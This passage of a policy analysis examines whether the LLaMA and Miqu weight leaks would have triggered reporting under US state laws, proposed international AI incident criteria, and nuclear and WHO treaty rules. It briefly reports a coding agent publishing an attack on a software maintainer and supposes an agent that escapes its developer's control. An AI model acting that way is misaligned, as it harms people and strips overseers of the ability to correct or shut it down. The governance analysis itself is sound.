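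### Cost, excess reports and confidentiality

The first argument for narrow duties is that reporting takes work. A four-line notice is quick to write, but lawyers and engineers have to decide whether to send it, and often the same engineers are investigating the incident. A developer that had to report the same theft in all three states would owe notices to four offices under two different deadlines. Arnold and Llerena accept part of this argument and suggest a simple first notice, with details to follow once the company has dealt with the incident, and longer deadlines for events that need no rapid response. The three laws also let states accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, which would reduce duplication if Congress passed one.

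Excess reporting is a more serious objection if legislators simply delete the injury condition. "Unauthorized access" could then include an employee who opened the wrong folder, or every new download of a model that had already leaked, and serious reports could get lost, as the Frontier Model Forum worries. But a drafter could avoid most of these reports by requiring one notice when weights first leave the control of the people allowed to hold them. Moran's bill similarly covers a failed theft only if the developer reasonably judges that it had a credible prospect of success.

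Confidentiality is harder to resolve because a useful report of stolen weights describes the weakness that let the thief in and may name the customer that lost the file. The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Moran's bill would also bar governments from using a report to regulate or punish the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. These protections make it safer for a developer to report candidly, but they don't protect the reports from a hacker who breaks into the agency that holds them.

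Too much secrecy would also make the reports less useful. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting has most of its burdens and few of its benefits if the information stays within a state agency with little authority. They expect the federal government to take the lead when national security is at stake. California must publish anonymised summaries of incidents every year from January 2027. If only one developer has lost a frontier model that year, readers may still be able to identify the developer.

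## Proposed international triggers that need no proof of harm

The three American state laws require a report of lost weights only after somebody is hurt, and on a strict reading so does the EU's AI Act. Two research proposals would drop that condition. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Alejandro Ortega, 2025) proposes a reporting duty for threats to American national security. Both proposals came after the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, which probably would not have qualified under either, mainly because the models could not do enough damage.

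### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues compared AI laws with incident rules from fields such as finance, health and cybersecurity. They considered 27 features of an incident and kept eight criteria. They left out intent, because investigators rarely know it at the start and it does not change what other countries need to do. It would therefore make no difference whether llamanon meant harm or whether the employee of Mistral's customer was merely an enthusiast.

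An assessor applies the criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination. "Alert" means other countries should receive a warning or support. "Discard" means the incident needs no international response, although a national authority may still follow up.

| Criterion | Question for the assessor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was AI present in the causal chain? | If not, discard |
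| 2. Scope | Does the incident belong to an excluded field, such as the military? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred? | If so, escalate |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? | If so, assess their harm together |
| 5. Harm | Has any recognised kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
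| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident, or responding to its spread, need international coordination? | Escalate, alert or continue |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Was severe harm narrowly averted, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

Lost weights come under criterion 3. The full text of the criterion is in a longer companion paper by Gomez and colleagues. The assessor asks whether somebody has exfiltrated the weights of a model whose "unmitigated capabilities pose a significant uplift in misuse risk", meaning that the model, without its safeguards, would give a wrongdoer significant extra help. Escalation also requires that nobody has confirmed containment. The other two events are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear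 weapon, and a developer losing any confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and colleagues propose escalating before harm is confirmed only if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the source of the danger and its results. Weight theft clearly meets the last condition. The developer can see that the file was taken but not what the thief does with it, while the police may see a crime without knowing which model was used. The paper concludes that if rules require confirmed harm, such incidents will typically come to light only after severe damage has spread.

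### A stress test without a stolen model

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten real incidents or clusters of incidents. For each one, they asked whether the framework would have escalated it, at which criterion, and on what evidence at different points in time. They then changed some of the facts to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
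| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | 5 |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | 6 |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | 8 |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | 6 |
| A coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer | Alert | 8 |
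| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | 1 |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | 1 |
| Russian military intelligence funded an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | 5 |
| A linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | 5 |

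None of the ten cases involved stolen or leaked weights, and criterion 3 did not determine the outcome of any of them. The shorter paper says the espionage case triggered immediate escalation, but the results in the companion paper show that it met none of the three conditions and was escalated because of the severity of the harm. Criterion 3 mattered only in hypothetical variants, for example if AI had helped to make the ricin, or if the coding agent had carried out cyberattacks on individuals and escaped its developer's control.

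The finding that harm-based triggers miss weight theft therefore depends on the wording of the laws and the argument about who can see what. The stress test adds little evidence for it. The test also did not show whether assessors would agree on what "significant uplift" means, which is the hardest judgement criterion 3 requires.

The military case gives some reason to doubt that they would. According to the companion paper, the framework excludes no field at criterion 2, yet Gomez and colleagues discarded the case at that criterion as outside the framework's scope. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some incidents differently, and they recommend exercises with policymakers and developers. A leak like LLaMA's would suit such an exercise because much of the record is public.

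### Criterion 1 and leaks caused by people

A person posted LLaMA on 4chan, and by Mensch's account a person also leaked Miqu. Because neither model caused its own leak, an assessor who asked only whether AI had caused the event might discard both leaks at criterion 1 and never reach the criterion for lost weights.

The companion paper's wording makes this unlikely. It requires only that AI was present in the causal chain, and an assessor with little confidence either way keeps the incident under review while looking for more evidence.

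The nearest precedent is the exposure of Moltbook's database. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens, which could have let an intruder impersonate AI agents. Gomez and colleagues placed the exposure on the boundary between an AI incident and an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but judged with low to medium confidence that it met criterion 1. Model theft is at least as closely connected with AI as the exposure of a database about AI agents.

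The two cases that failed criterion 1 were different. There was no public evidence that anyone had used AI in the ricin plot. Before the school shooting, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations, so AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not part of its cause. A strict assessor could compare a leak to the shooting because no AI acted in either, but criterion 3 would then hardly ever apply to weights that a human had stolen, which can't be what its drafters wanted.

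The order of the criteria should therefore not have led an assessor to discard LLaMA or Miqu. Still, rewriting criterion 1 so that an incident also passes if an AI model is lost would be safer, because an official in a hurry may read only the heading.

### LLaMA and Miqu at the later criteria

The word "exfiltration" in criterion 3 causes the same problem as in the EU's Code of Practice. Presser took LLaMA from Meta's servers without approval, but llamanon may have been entitled to the copy that started the leak. The reason for the criterion applies equally to both cases, because the developer is equally unable to see misuse however the file got out.

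Nobody could have confirmed that either model was contained, because LLaMA was on a torrent and Miqu's files stayed on a public page. This condition would spare a developer only if, for example, a stolen disk was recovered before anyone had copied it.

Both leaks most likely fail on capability. LLaMA had no safeguards to remove, so its unmitigated capabilities were those of the model people downloaded. It gave spammers a cheap text generator, but Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no documented wave of malicious use, and a spammer could already rent a comparable model. According to Ortega, OpenAI rated GPT-4o, its leading model in mid-2024, as a low risk for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. LLaMA and Miqu were considerably weaker than GPT-4o, so they were probably no more dangerous, although the rating was OpenAI's own.

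An assessor would then check whether the leaks formed a pattern. They had a similar cause, since in both cases somebody trusted with a copy apparently passed it on. But Gomez and colleagues group incidents only if they occur within about 30 days of each other when they share a technical cause, 60 days when the models were deployed in a similar way, and 90 days when they involve a similar capability. Miqu appeared about 330 days after LLaMA, so the assessor would treat the leaks separately.

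Neither leak would have reached level 4 for harm under criterion 5. The result under criterion 6 depends on what counts as harm. In the companion paper, confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate, with no minimum severity, so a few proven cases of LLaMA-written spam in France and the United States might have qualified. The shorter paper requires both level 4 harm and cross-border spread, and treats less severe cases with cross-border relevance as alerts.

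Criterion 6 concerns harm itself, and a copy on somebody's disk is a risk of harm, so the better answer for both leaks is to continue. An assessor could instead escalate both by treating the spread of the copies as harm that was still propagating. The companion paper mentions weight exfiltration as a way for a harmful capability to spread, and containing either leak would have needed action in several countries.

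The irreversibility of a leak does not change this. Gomez and colleagues express the overall damage from an incident as:

I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ

C is the cost per affected person or organisation, N is the number affected, and D is the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 to 1. Cᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal state. D is 1 for the later stages of recovery if the responsible party cannot regain control, as neither Meta nor Mistral could. But if nobody has been harmed, N is zero, so the first term is zero even if the leak is permanent. Criterion 7 also concerns irreversible harm, so a harmless leak does not meet it.

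Criterion 8 would not have produced an alert either, because it covers averted incidents only if they could have caused level 4 or 5 harm. On the facts now known, the assessor would discard both leaks at the end of the sequence.

LLaMA's first few days are a harder case. Gomez and colleagues want assessors to start with a provisional rating of high severity when the consequences are uncertain and may be irreversible, because a government that downgrades an incident too early can permanently lose options. Clark similarly warned that nobody knew LLaMA's full capabilities. A cautious assessor might therefore have escalated the leak on 3 March 2023 and withdrawn the escalation after testing the model. The same treatment would have been hard to justify for Miqu in January 2024, because people had been using the stronger GPT-4 for ten months.

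### A capability test that works on the first day

Gomez and Machado's summary of the framework mentions "model weight exfiltration" but omits the conditions on capability and containment. A legislator who copied the summary's wording would create a much broader trigger than the framework's. Many companies train or adapt small models for jobs such as sorting invoices, and the weights of any of these models can leak. Officials would soon stop reading the notices if every such leak required an international response.

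Any excess of reports would come from covering too many companies. The leading developers have lost few models, and LLaMA and Miqu would have produced two notices in eleven months. A national authority could easily handle every loss reported by a dozen large developers, including losses of weak models, and would learn how weights leak. International escalation takes up many governments' time, so a capability test makes more sense at that stage.

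Any such test has to work quickly. Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU's definition of a serious incident for using terms such as "serious harm to a person's health" without a threshold that a developer can measure. Their own term, "significant uplift", has the same weakness. It doesn't specify how much extra help is significant, or whether to compare the leaked model with a search engine, models already free to download or the best commercial model. LLaMA looks much more important when compared with the free models than with the best commercial one.

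An outsider would have struggled to apply any of these standards to Miqu. None of the tests users had run measured whether the model could help somebody attack a power station, and for several days an official would not have known which company to ask.

Gomez and colleagues suggest remedying the EU's definition by agreeing on measurable proxies before an incident happens, which would also improve their own criterion. A developer could test each model before giving anyone the weights and record whether losing them would require escalation. If the weights leaked, staff would only have to look up the answer. The record would need updating, because a model that was dangerous one year may be weaker than a freely available model the next.

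### Ortega's 24-hour duty

Ortega, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (not the engineer who built a chatbot from LLaMA), also proposes doing the assessment before an incident. A developer would write a "national security case" before publicly deploying a frontier AI system. This is a structured argument that the system does not pose a threat such as a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones, each supported by evidence. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws.

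An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim" in that document, even if no one has been hurt. The developer must notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.

A leak would count if it undermined the developer's argument that the model was safe. If Meta had argued that LLaMA was safe because only vetted researchers had access, the torrent would have destroyed that argument, and Meta would have had to report the leak. If Meta had argued that LLaMA was too weak to help anyone carry out a serious attack, the argument would have survived the leak. Developers of weak models would choose the second argument, while developers of dangerous ones would have to rely on safeguards and restricted access. The definition therefore takes capability into account without setting a fixed threshold that would soon go out of date.

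New evidence about a model could also be a trigger. Early users thought LLaMA performed badly until Presser changed the default settings. If Meta's case had relied on tests with poor settings, Presser's discovery might have been reportable even though the leak was not.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the developer writes the document that determines what it must report. A company could make its claims so vague that almost nothing would weaken them. An agency would need to check the quality of the cases before relying on the incidents developers report under them.

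Neither leak fits well within the scope of Ortega's proposal, which covers publicly deployed systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. LLaMA arguably met the capability condition for its first few days, before GPT-4 appeared, but Meta had given it only to approved researchers. Miqu was an early-access model that Mistral had never released as a public product, and it was weaker than GPT-4. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for systems they use internally, which would close part of this gap. He also wrote that the AI systems publicly available in March 2025 did not appear to pose much danger, so it would be odd to treat these older models as threats to national security under his proposal.

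If both leaks had qualified, whether each company met the 24-hour limit would have depended on when it discovered the leak. If Meta had found the torrent when llamanon posted it on 2 March, its notice would have been due on 3 March. A notice on 6 March, the day of its first takedown requests, would have been three days late. If Meta had not discovered the leak until 6 March, the same notice would have been on time. Mistral's notice on 31 January could also have been on time or up to four days late.

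Early notice might have helped in LLaMA's case. The download link in the torrent still worked on 3 March, and if Meta had disabled it that day, Presser could not have downloaded the weights as fast as he did. Meta could have done this without a government's involvement, but a 24-hour deadline would have given it a reason to investigate over the weekend.

Ortega would let the agency coordinate an emergency containment, then obtain documents and extensive access to the model to find the cause. After the LLaMA leak, the agency could have asked for the list of approved applicants and their download links. It could also have asked American hosts to remove copies, but it could not have asked the thousands of strangers who may already have had one.

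The agency's last power would probably have been the most useful. After finding the cause of an incident, it could require all relevant developers to improve their security, even those that had lost nothing. An investigation of the LLaMA leak could have led to a rule requiring developers to mark every copy of the weights they hand out, or to let outsiders use a model only on the developer's servers. Such a rule might have prevented a leak like Miqu's ten months later, although an American agency would have had little authority over a French company's dealings with its customers.

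### Channels that could have carried a notice

Gomez and colleagues found no existing arrangement that was all three of mandatory, specific to AI and international. European rules on financial and network security require cross-border notices but cover AI only incidentally, while the commitments from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris are voluntary and set no thresholds for action. The criteria from Gomez and colleagues don't fill the gap, since they name no authority to notify and set no deadline in days or hours.

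In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in frontier AI. Members could plausibly use it to share news of a weight theft. It would not have helped in either leak, because the Forum did not exist in March 2023 and neither Meta nor Mistral was a member in January 2024.

Even today, a notice to the Forum's members would only warn other developers. They could check whether the same applicant or customer held their weights, which would help after a leak like Miqu's. But they could not order a website to remove a file, and the agreement does not replace a report to a government. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers use bodies such as the Forum to share categories and trends without revealing confidential details. After a leak, though, the details matter most, because another developer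 can act on a careless customer's name but can do very little with a quarterly total.

In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Governments can use such a channel to share only what they already know. The US government would have had to learn of the LLaMA leak from Meta or the press before it could tell China, and it would have had no special knowledge of Miqu, which belonged to a French company.

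Public leaks are also the easiest to discuss with a rival. Telling China about the LLaMA leak on 6 March 2023 would have revealed only what 4chan users already knew. If a thief had taken the weights secretly, an American warning would have revealed that a copy existed outside the developer's control and might be for sale. Washington would be even more reluctant to give one if it suspected that the thief worked for the Chinese government.

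## Nuclear and disease reporting rules applied to the two leaks

No international arrangement on AI obliges a state to warn others about lost weights, but states long ago accepted such duties for nuclear accidents, stolen nuclear material and disease outbreaks. Applying those rules to LLaMA and Miqu means substituting weights for plutonium and viruses, and the result often depends on how the substitution is made. With the most natural substitutions, the treaty on nuclear accidents would probably not have required notice of either leak, while the treaty on nuclear theft would probably have required notice of both. The health regulations would have required notice of the LLaMA leak and, less certainly, of the Miqu leak.

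The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Article 5 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material covers theft. States rewrote the article in 2005, and the new version entered into force on 8 May 2016, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021). The agency receives notices under both conventions.

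The International Health Regulations require states to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the text as amended in 2024 and gives 19 September 2025 as the date the amendments take effect for most states. The amendments do not bind states that rejected them, but both versions have the same 24-hour deadline and the same four questions for deciding what to report.

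| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident | A release of radioactive material that could matter for radiological safety in another state | "Forthwith" | States that are or may be physically affected, and the IAEA |
| Nuclear theft | Theft, robbery or other unlawful taking of nuclear material, or a credible threat of it | "As soon as possible" | States that appear to be concerned and, where appropriate, the IAEA and other organisations |
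| Disease | An event that may be a public health emergency of international concern | 24 hours after assessment | WHO |

### "Safety significance" for another state

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers accidents at reactors, or in other listed nuclear activities, that release radioactive material or are likely to. The release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Under Article 2, the responsible state must immediately report the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location, and promptly provide any other information it has that could help limit the consequences.

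Adapting the nuclear reporting rule to model weights requires five substitutions. Training, storing or distributing a model replaces the nuclear activity, and the weights replace the radioactive material. A release happens when the weights reach people the developer did not approve. Safety from misuse of the model replaces radiological safety, and an international AI body, which does not exist, replaces the IAEA. A state would then have to notify other states when weights leak from a developer or holder under its jurisdiction and the leak could affect safety abroad.

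The word "accident" also needs defining, because llamanon presumably posted LLaMA on purpose. Nuclear law treats deliberate damage separately. The Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) contains its own duty to warn states likely to be affected by sabotage. But as far as anyone knows, neither developer intended its model to leak, so "accident" is best translated as a loss that the developer did not intend.

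Model weights can cross a border within minutes by torrent or by download from Hugging Face, so any public leak would meet the requirement of a transboundary release. Whether it had to be reported would then depend on its "safety significance", which the convention does not define. For radiation, an official can estimate the dose that people across the border will receive and compare it with a safety limit, but there is no equivalent unit for a language model.

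Counting any misuse abroad as significant would be a useless standard, because almost any leaked text generator would meet it. LLaMA would meet it if one spammer in another country used the model. Under a stricter standard, a leak would be significant only if it gave people in another state a harmful ability they did not have before. People could already use GPT-3, a model of similar ability, through OpenAI's servers. The LLaMA leak gave them a model that no company could monitor or switch off, which is a real but modest difference for a system of that ability.

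The standard closest to the convention's purpose is whether a warning would give another state reason to protect its residents differently. Article 5 lists the information a state must supply, including weather forecasts, radiation measurements and protective measures planned outside the site. A neighbouring state needs this information to decide, for example, whether to keep people indoors. After the LLaMA leak, a foreign government could have told banks and email providers to expect more fluent phishing. But it could have given the same advice based on press reports, and the advice would have been sensible even without the leak.

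LLaMA therefore probably falls short, and Miqu falls further short because the stronger GPT-4 was already on sale. But the convention covers any release that "may" cross a border and "could" be significant, and nobody had tested LLaMA thoroughly in its first days. Article 3 suits that situation better than Article 2 because it lets a state give notice voluntarily when an accident does not meet the conditions. For a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, Article 2's stricter duty would apply from the first day, because a warned government could tighten checks on laboratories and suppliers.

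### The states "concerned" by a stolen file

Article 5(2) of the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) requires a state to take appropriate steps to inform other states of "any theft, robbery or other unlawful taking" of nuclear material, even if nobody has been hurt. The duty also covers credible threats of theft, so it can begin before any material is missing.

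The version for weights can keep the term "unlawful taking." It replaces nuclear material with weights that a developer lets only approved people hold, recovering the material with removing the copies, and the IAEA, again, with the AI body.

The first substitution is the most contestable. A translation that covers a whole class of restricted weights, including weak models, is closer to the convention's approach, which defines nuclear material by its composition and sets no minimum quantity. Uranium qualifies once it is even slightly more enriched than in nature, although nobody could build a bomb from it at that level. Someone could still argue that plutonium corresponds only to models capable of helping to cause mass casualties, in which case neither leak would count.

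Both leaks probably involved people trusted with a copy. The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* deals with such people in Article 7, which requires states to punish "embezzlement or fraudulent obtaining" as well as theft. An embezzler misuses something entrusted to them, which is close to what Mensch described. Fraudulent obtaining would cover an applicant who lied on Meta's form.

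Article 5 does not repeat either term, but its general words "other unlawful taking" should cover insiders. A strict lawyer might argue that people who already hold the material do not "take" it when they pass it on. On that reading, a state would absurdly not have to warn anyone about a warehouse manager who drove off with its uranium. Both leaks would therefore have been reportable, assuming that it was unlawful for the researcher and the employee to share the files. In LLaMA's case, Presser's download from Meta's own servers may also count as a taking.

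Deciding whom to tell is harder. The notifying state tells whichever states "appear to it to be concerned". After a truck of uranium disappears, these might be the owner's state, the state across the nearest border and any state on the likely smuggling route. LLaMA's torrent had no such route. Anyone who joins a torrent can see some of the other participants' internet addresses, so investigators could have identified some of the countries where people were downloading the files. But the list of countries would have kept growing.

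The concerned states could be every state with internet access or only those that could help. The rest of Article 5 gives some support to the narrower reading, since it has concerned states exchange information to protect threatened material or recover stolen material. Under the narrower reading, the concerned states for LLaMA would have included the country of the applicant whose download link was in the torrent, if Meta traced the link, and any country where a website hosted copies. For Miqu, they would have included the customer's country and the United States, where Hugging Face is based.

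The best solution is to use both readings, each for different information. Sending every government the name of Mistral's customer would have helped nobody, so the AI body could send every state a short warning that the weights had leaked and give the names and technical details only to the few states able to investigate.

Even the states concerned might have learned little. The convention makes cooperation subject to national law, and Article 6 allows a state to withhold information that its law protects or whose disclosure would endanger its security. A government could therefore comply by reporting a theft without describing the weakness that made it possible.

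### The four questions of the health regulations

The health regulations are the easiest of these rules to apply to a leak because they include a worked-out procedure. They also suit cases without known harm, since WHO's text defines an "event" as a manifestation of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". If we replace disease with harmful use of a model, a leak counts as an event even before anyone has misused the file.

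Annex 2 begins with four diseases so dangerous that a state must notify WHO of even a single case: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other worrying events, officials answer four questions, and the state must notify WHO if the answer to any two is yes. Otherwise, the state does not notify WHO yet but reassesses when it learns more.

The version for weights replaces public health impact with impact on public safety, the infectious agent with the weights, and WHO with the AI body. It also replaces restrictions on travel and trade with restrictions on the model, its developer or products built on it.

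| Question for leaked weights | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact on public safety serious? | No, though contestable in the first days | No |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes, though contestable once the source was known |
| Is there a significant risk that copies will cross borders? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international restrictions? | No, though contestable | No, though contestable |
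| Number of yes answers | 2 | 2 |
| Result | Notify | Notify |

WHO's guidance counts an event's impact as serious if the number of cases is high for the place and time, if the event has the potential for a high impact, or if the state needs outside help. A serious risk can exist even when few or no people have fallen ill. The LLaMA leak is better judged not serious, because nobody had documented a wave of misuse after it and the harms people expected were mostly spam and fraud. An official deciding in the first week could have defended calling it serious, because VICE reported at the time that the exact implications were unclear. The case for judging the Miqu leak not serious is stronger, given how long people had been using GPT-4.

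Read literally, the point about outside help could change both answers, because neither the United States nor France could have removed copies from computers abroad on its own. But the examples in the guidance are shortages of staff, laboratories, medicines and protective equipment, which other states can supply, whereas they could not have supplied a way to recall a torrent.

**Unusualness.** LLaMA was the first well-known leak of a leading company's language model. WHO's examples of unexpected events include a disease that nobody has previously reported. A first leak is comparable, even if Meta should have seen it coming, as the two senators later argued.

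Miqu leaked eleven months after LLaMA and by a similar route, which weakens the case for calling it unusual. But WHO gives an unknown source as an example of an unusual event, and outsiders did not know where Miqu came from until Mensch's statement on 31 January 2024. After that, the question is harder to decide. The leak still seems unusual, since two leaks in eleven months are too few to be routine, but a reasonable official could have disagreed.

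To assess spread, the guidance asks about possible cross-border movement of "the agent, vehicle or host". Weights correspond to the agent, and copies were likely to reach other countries, so the answer is plainly yes for both leaks. If "spread" instead meant the spread of harm, neither leak would clearly qualify, and each would have only one yes answer.

**Restrictions.** No government is known to have restricted Meta's or Mistral's products because of these leaks. WHO's guidance suggests answering yes if an event has prompted questions from foreign officials or the international media. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) had appeared in the American magazine Fortune by 8 March, and the British trade publication Computing covered the same leak in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The American site VentureBeat covered the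 leak of a model from Mistral, a French company. If any foreign reporter asked for details, a literal reading of the guidance could support a yes for either leak. But press interest is weak evidence that a government is about to block a model, and WHO describes these examples as non-binding, so no is the better answer.

Either result would reverse if one of its two yes answers changed to no. If LLaMA's leak had not been unusual, the only yes left would have been on spread, and the United States would not have had to notify. Changing the answer on seriousness or restrictions to yes would make no difference, because two yes answers are already enough. The Miqu result is less secure because its yes on unusualness is weaker. If an official answered no on that question, France would have had to notify only if the official answered yes on seriousness or restrictions.

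A deeper problem with the two-yes rule is that weights on a public website can always spread internationally, so the question about international spread is always answered yes. In medicine, that question helps distinguish food poisoning at a wedding from a new influenza virus. For these weights, one further yes is enough to require an international notice, so even the first leak of an invoice-sorting model would need one because it would be unusual.

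WHO can tolerate some unnecessary notices because a notice does not itself declare an emergency. The Director-General decides later whether to declare one, after consulting the state and a committee of experts, and WHO generally does not share the state's report with other states at first. An AI body with a small staff could not handle unnecessary notices as well. It would do better to require a report only if the state judges the loss serious, except for a list of especially dangerous models whose loss the state would always have to report. WHO's rules include a similar list of diseases, headed by smallpox. LLaMA and Miqu would not have been on such a list of models.

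If France was unsure about Miqu, it could have kept WHO informed and consulted it under Article 8. That article covers events that do not require notification, particularly when the state lacks the information to answer the questions. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that the recent amendments changed "may" to "should", so a state in doubt is now expected to take these steps.

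### The 24-hour dates

Under the health regulations, the 24-hour reporting period starts when the state has assessed the event, whereas under most of the AI rules the period starts when the developer becomes aware of it. Annex 1 requires states to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A state that takes the full 48 hours to assess a report and the full 24 hours to send its notice does so three days after the report arrives, the same time that New York and Illinois give a developer.

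| Leak | When the state might have learned of it | Notice due if it assessed the leak the same day | Notice due if it took 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 2 March 2023, when llamanon posted the torrent | 3 March | 5 March |
| LLaMA | 6 March, when Meta requested takedowns | 7 March | 9 March |
| Miqu | 26 January 2024, the earliest likely date of the upload | 27 January | 29 January |
| Miqu | 28 January, the date VentureBeat reported | 29 January | 31 January |
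| Miqu | 31 January, when Mensch made his statement | 1 February | 3 February |

If the reported hour of the LLaMA posting is right, the earliest deadline would have been about 16:15 UTC on 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) gives the same hour, but the hour may come from Analytics India Magazine.

A notice from Washington on 6 March could therefore have been three days late, one day late or early. The nuclear conventions set no deadline in hours, so under them people could only argue about whether the government had waited without good reason.

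All of these dates apply only if the government knew of the leaks. The health regulations bind states, and a state usually hears of an outbreak because Annex 1 requires local health services to pass reports upwards immediately. Meta and Mistral had no comparable duty. A treaty on weights would need national laws requiring developers, and preferably everyone else who held the weights, to report a loss.

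Under Articles 9 and 10 of the International Health Regulations, WHO can assess reports from sources other than the state concerned and ask that state to verify them. The state then has 24 hours to reply, at least with an acknowledgement, and to supply the information it has. An AI body with the same powers that asked the US government about the LLaMA torrent on 3 March could have expected a reply by 4 March. If it had asked the French government about Miqu on 30 January, a reply would have been due on 31 January, the day Mensch confirmed the leak.

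### The state that would have had to notify

Each treaty identifies the notifying state differently. Under the accident convention, it is the state whose facilities or activities were involved, or which has jurisdiction over the people or companies running them. Under the health regulations, it is the state where the event occurs. Article 5 of the theft convention refers to "a State Party", so any state that knew of the theft could have had a duty to inform others.

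For LLaMA, the United States is the right answer under all three. Meta is an American company, it decided who received the weights, and only the US government could easily have made it disclose which applicant had received the link in the torrent. llamanon may have been in another country, since Meta accepted applications from around the world. In that case the posting also happened on that country's territory, but its government would have had no practical way to know until Meta or the United States told it.

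Three states could have been responsible for reporting the Miqu leak. France had jurisdiction over Mistral. The customer's state, which nobody has disclosed, was probably where control of the file was lost. The accident convention also lists storage among its activities, and a customer keeping the weights on its own servers resembles storage. Hugging Face was based in the United States, so a literal reader could say that the release happened there.

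France should have had the duty to notify, because Mistral could check within hours whether the uploaded files were its own and knew who had received them. American officials could have found the page, but they would not have known whose model it was. The customer's state might have learned of the leak first if the employee had confessed, and it should then have had to tell France immediately. If the customer was French, the same government would have had both duties.

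This allocation gives the main duty to the developer's home state, which none of the treaties does explicitly. Read literally, the treaties could have given several states a duty. Duplicate notices would have done little harm in these cases, but a gap in the duties would have meant no notice. A weights treaty should still not copy the import rule in Article 9 of the health regulations unchanged. Under that rule, states are to report, as far as practicable, a risk from abroad that reaches them through imported cases or contaminated goods. If a downloaded copy counted as an import, nearly every government could have had to report LLaMA.

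The health regulations have the best rule for who should be told first. The notifying state tells one organisation, which can warn other states in confidence. Under this rule, the United States would not have had to decide within a day which countries the LLaMA torrent affected.

### Recovery, containment and copying

The theft convention is written for a stolen object that still exists in one place and might be found. It requires states to have measures to locate and recover missing material, and to return what they recover. A theft of uranium also leaves less in the store, so an inspection can reveal it. Copying weights leaves the original file untouched, so Meta could not have discovered the leak by counting its files. Police who seized one downloader's disk would have left the other copies in circulation.

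An outbreak is a closer comparison because pathogens, like leaked weights, can multiply. But health officials can isolate patients, trace their contacts and vaccinate people who have not been infected, and an outbreak ends when transmission stops. A copy of LLaMA stored on a disk will work just as well in ten years, even if nobody shares it. In other respects, a leak is less serious than an outbreak. Weights do nothing until somebody runs them on suitable hardware. A leaked model also matters less once the public can freely download a better one, whereas smallpox would be just as dangerous if a worse virus appeared.

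A notice could still have helped prevent the next leak. According to Computing, Meta said after the LLaMA leak that it would keep sharing the model with approved researchers. A government that received a prompt notice could have asked Meta to pause new approvals until it had traced the leak, much as health inspectors close a contaminated well while they test the water. A pause might have kept the same weakness from exposing later models, though it would not have recovered any leaked copies.

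Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies develop much of it. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The two leaks support this view. The nuclear duty to help recover stolen material would have achieved almost nothing in these cases, but the duty to warn early could transfer to AI with few changes.

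Treaties that rely on self-reporting also let states hide their failures. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined five international security arrangements and found that relying on self-reporting had weakened the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then investigated.

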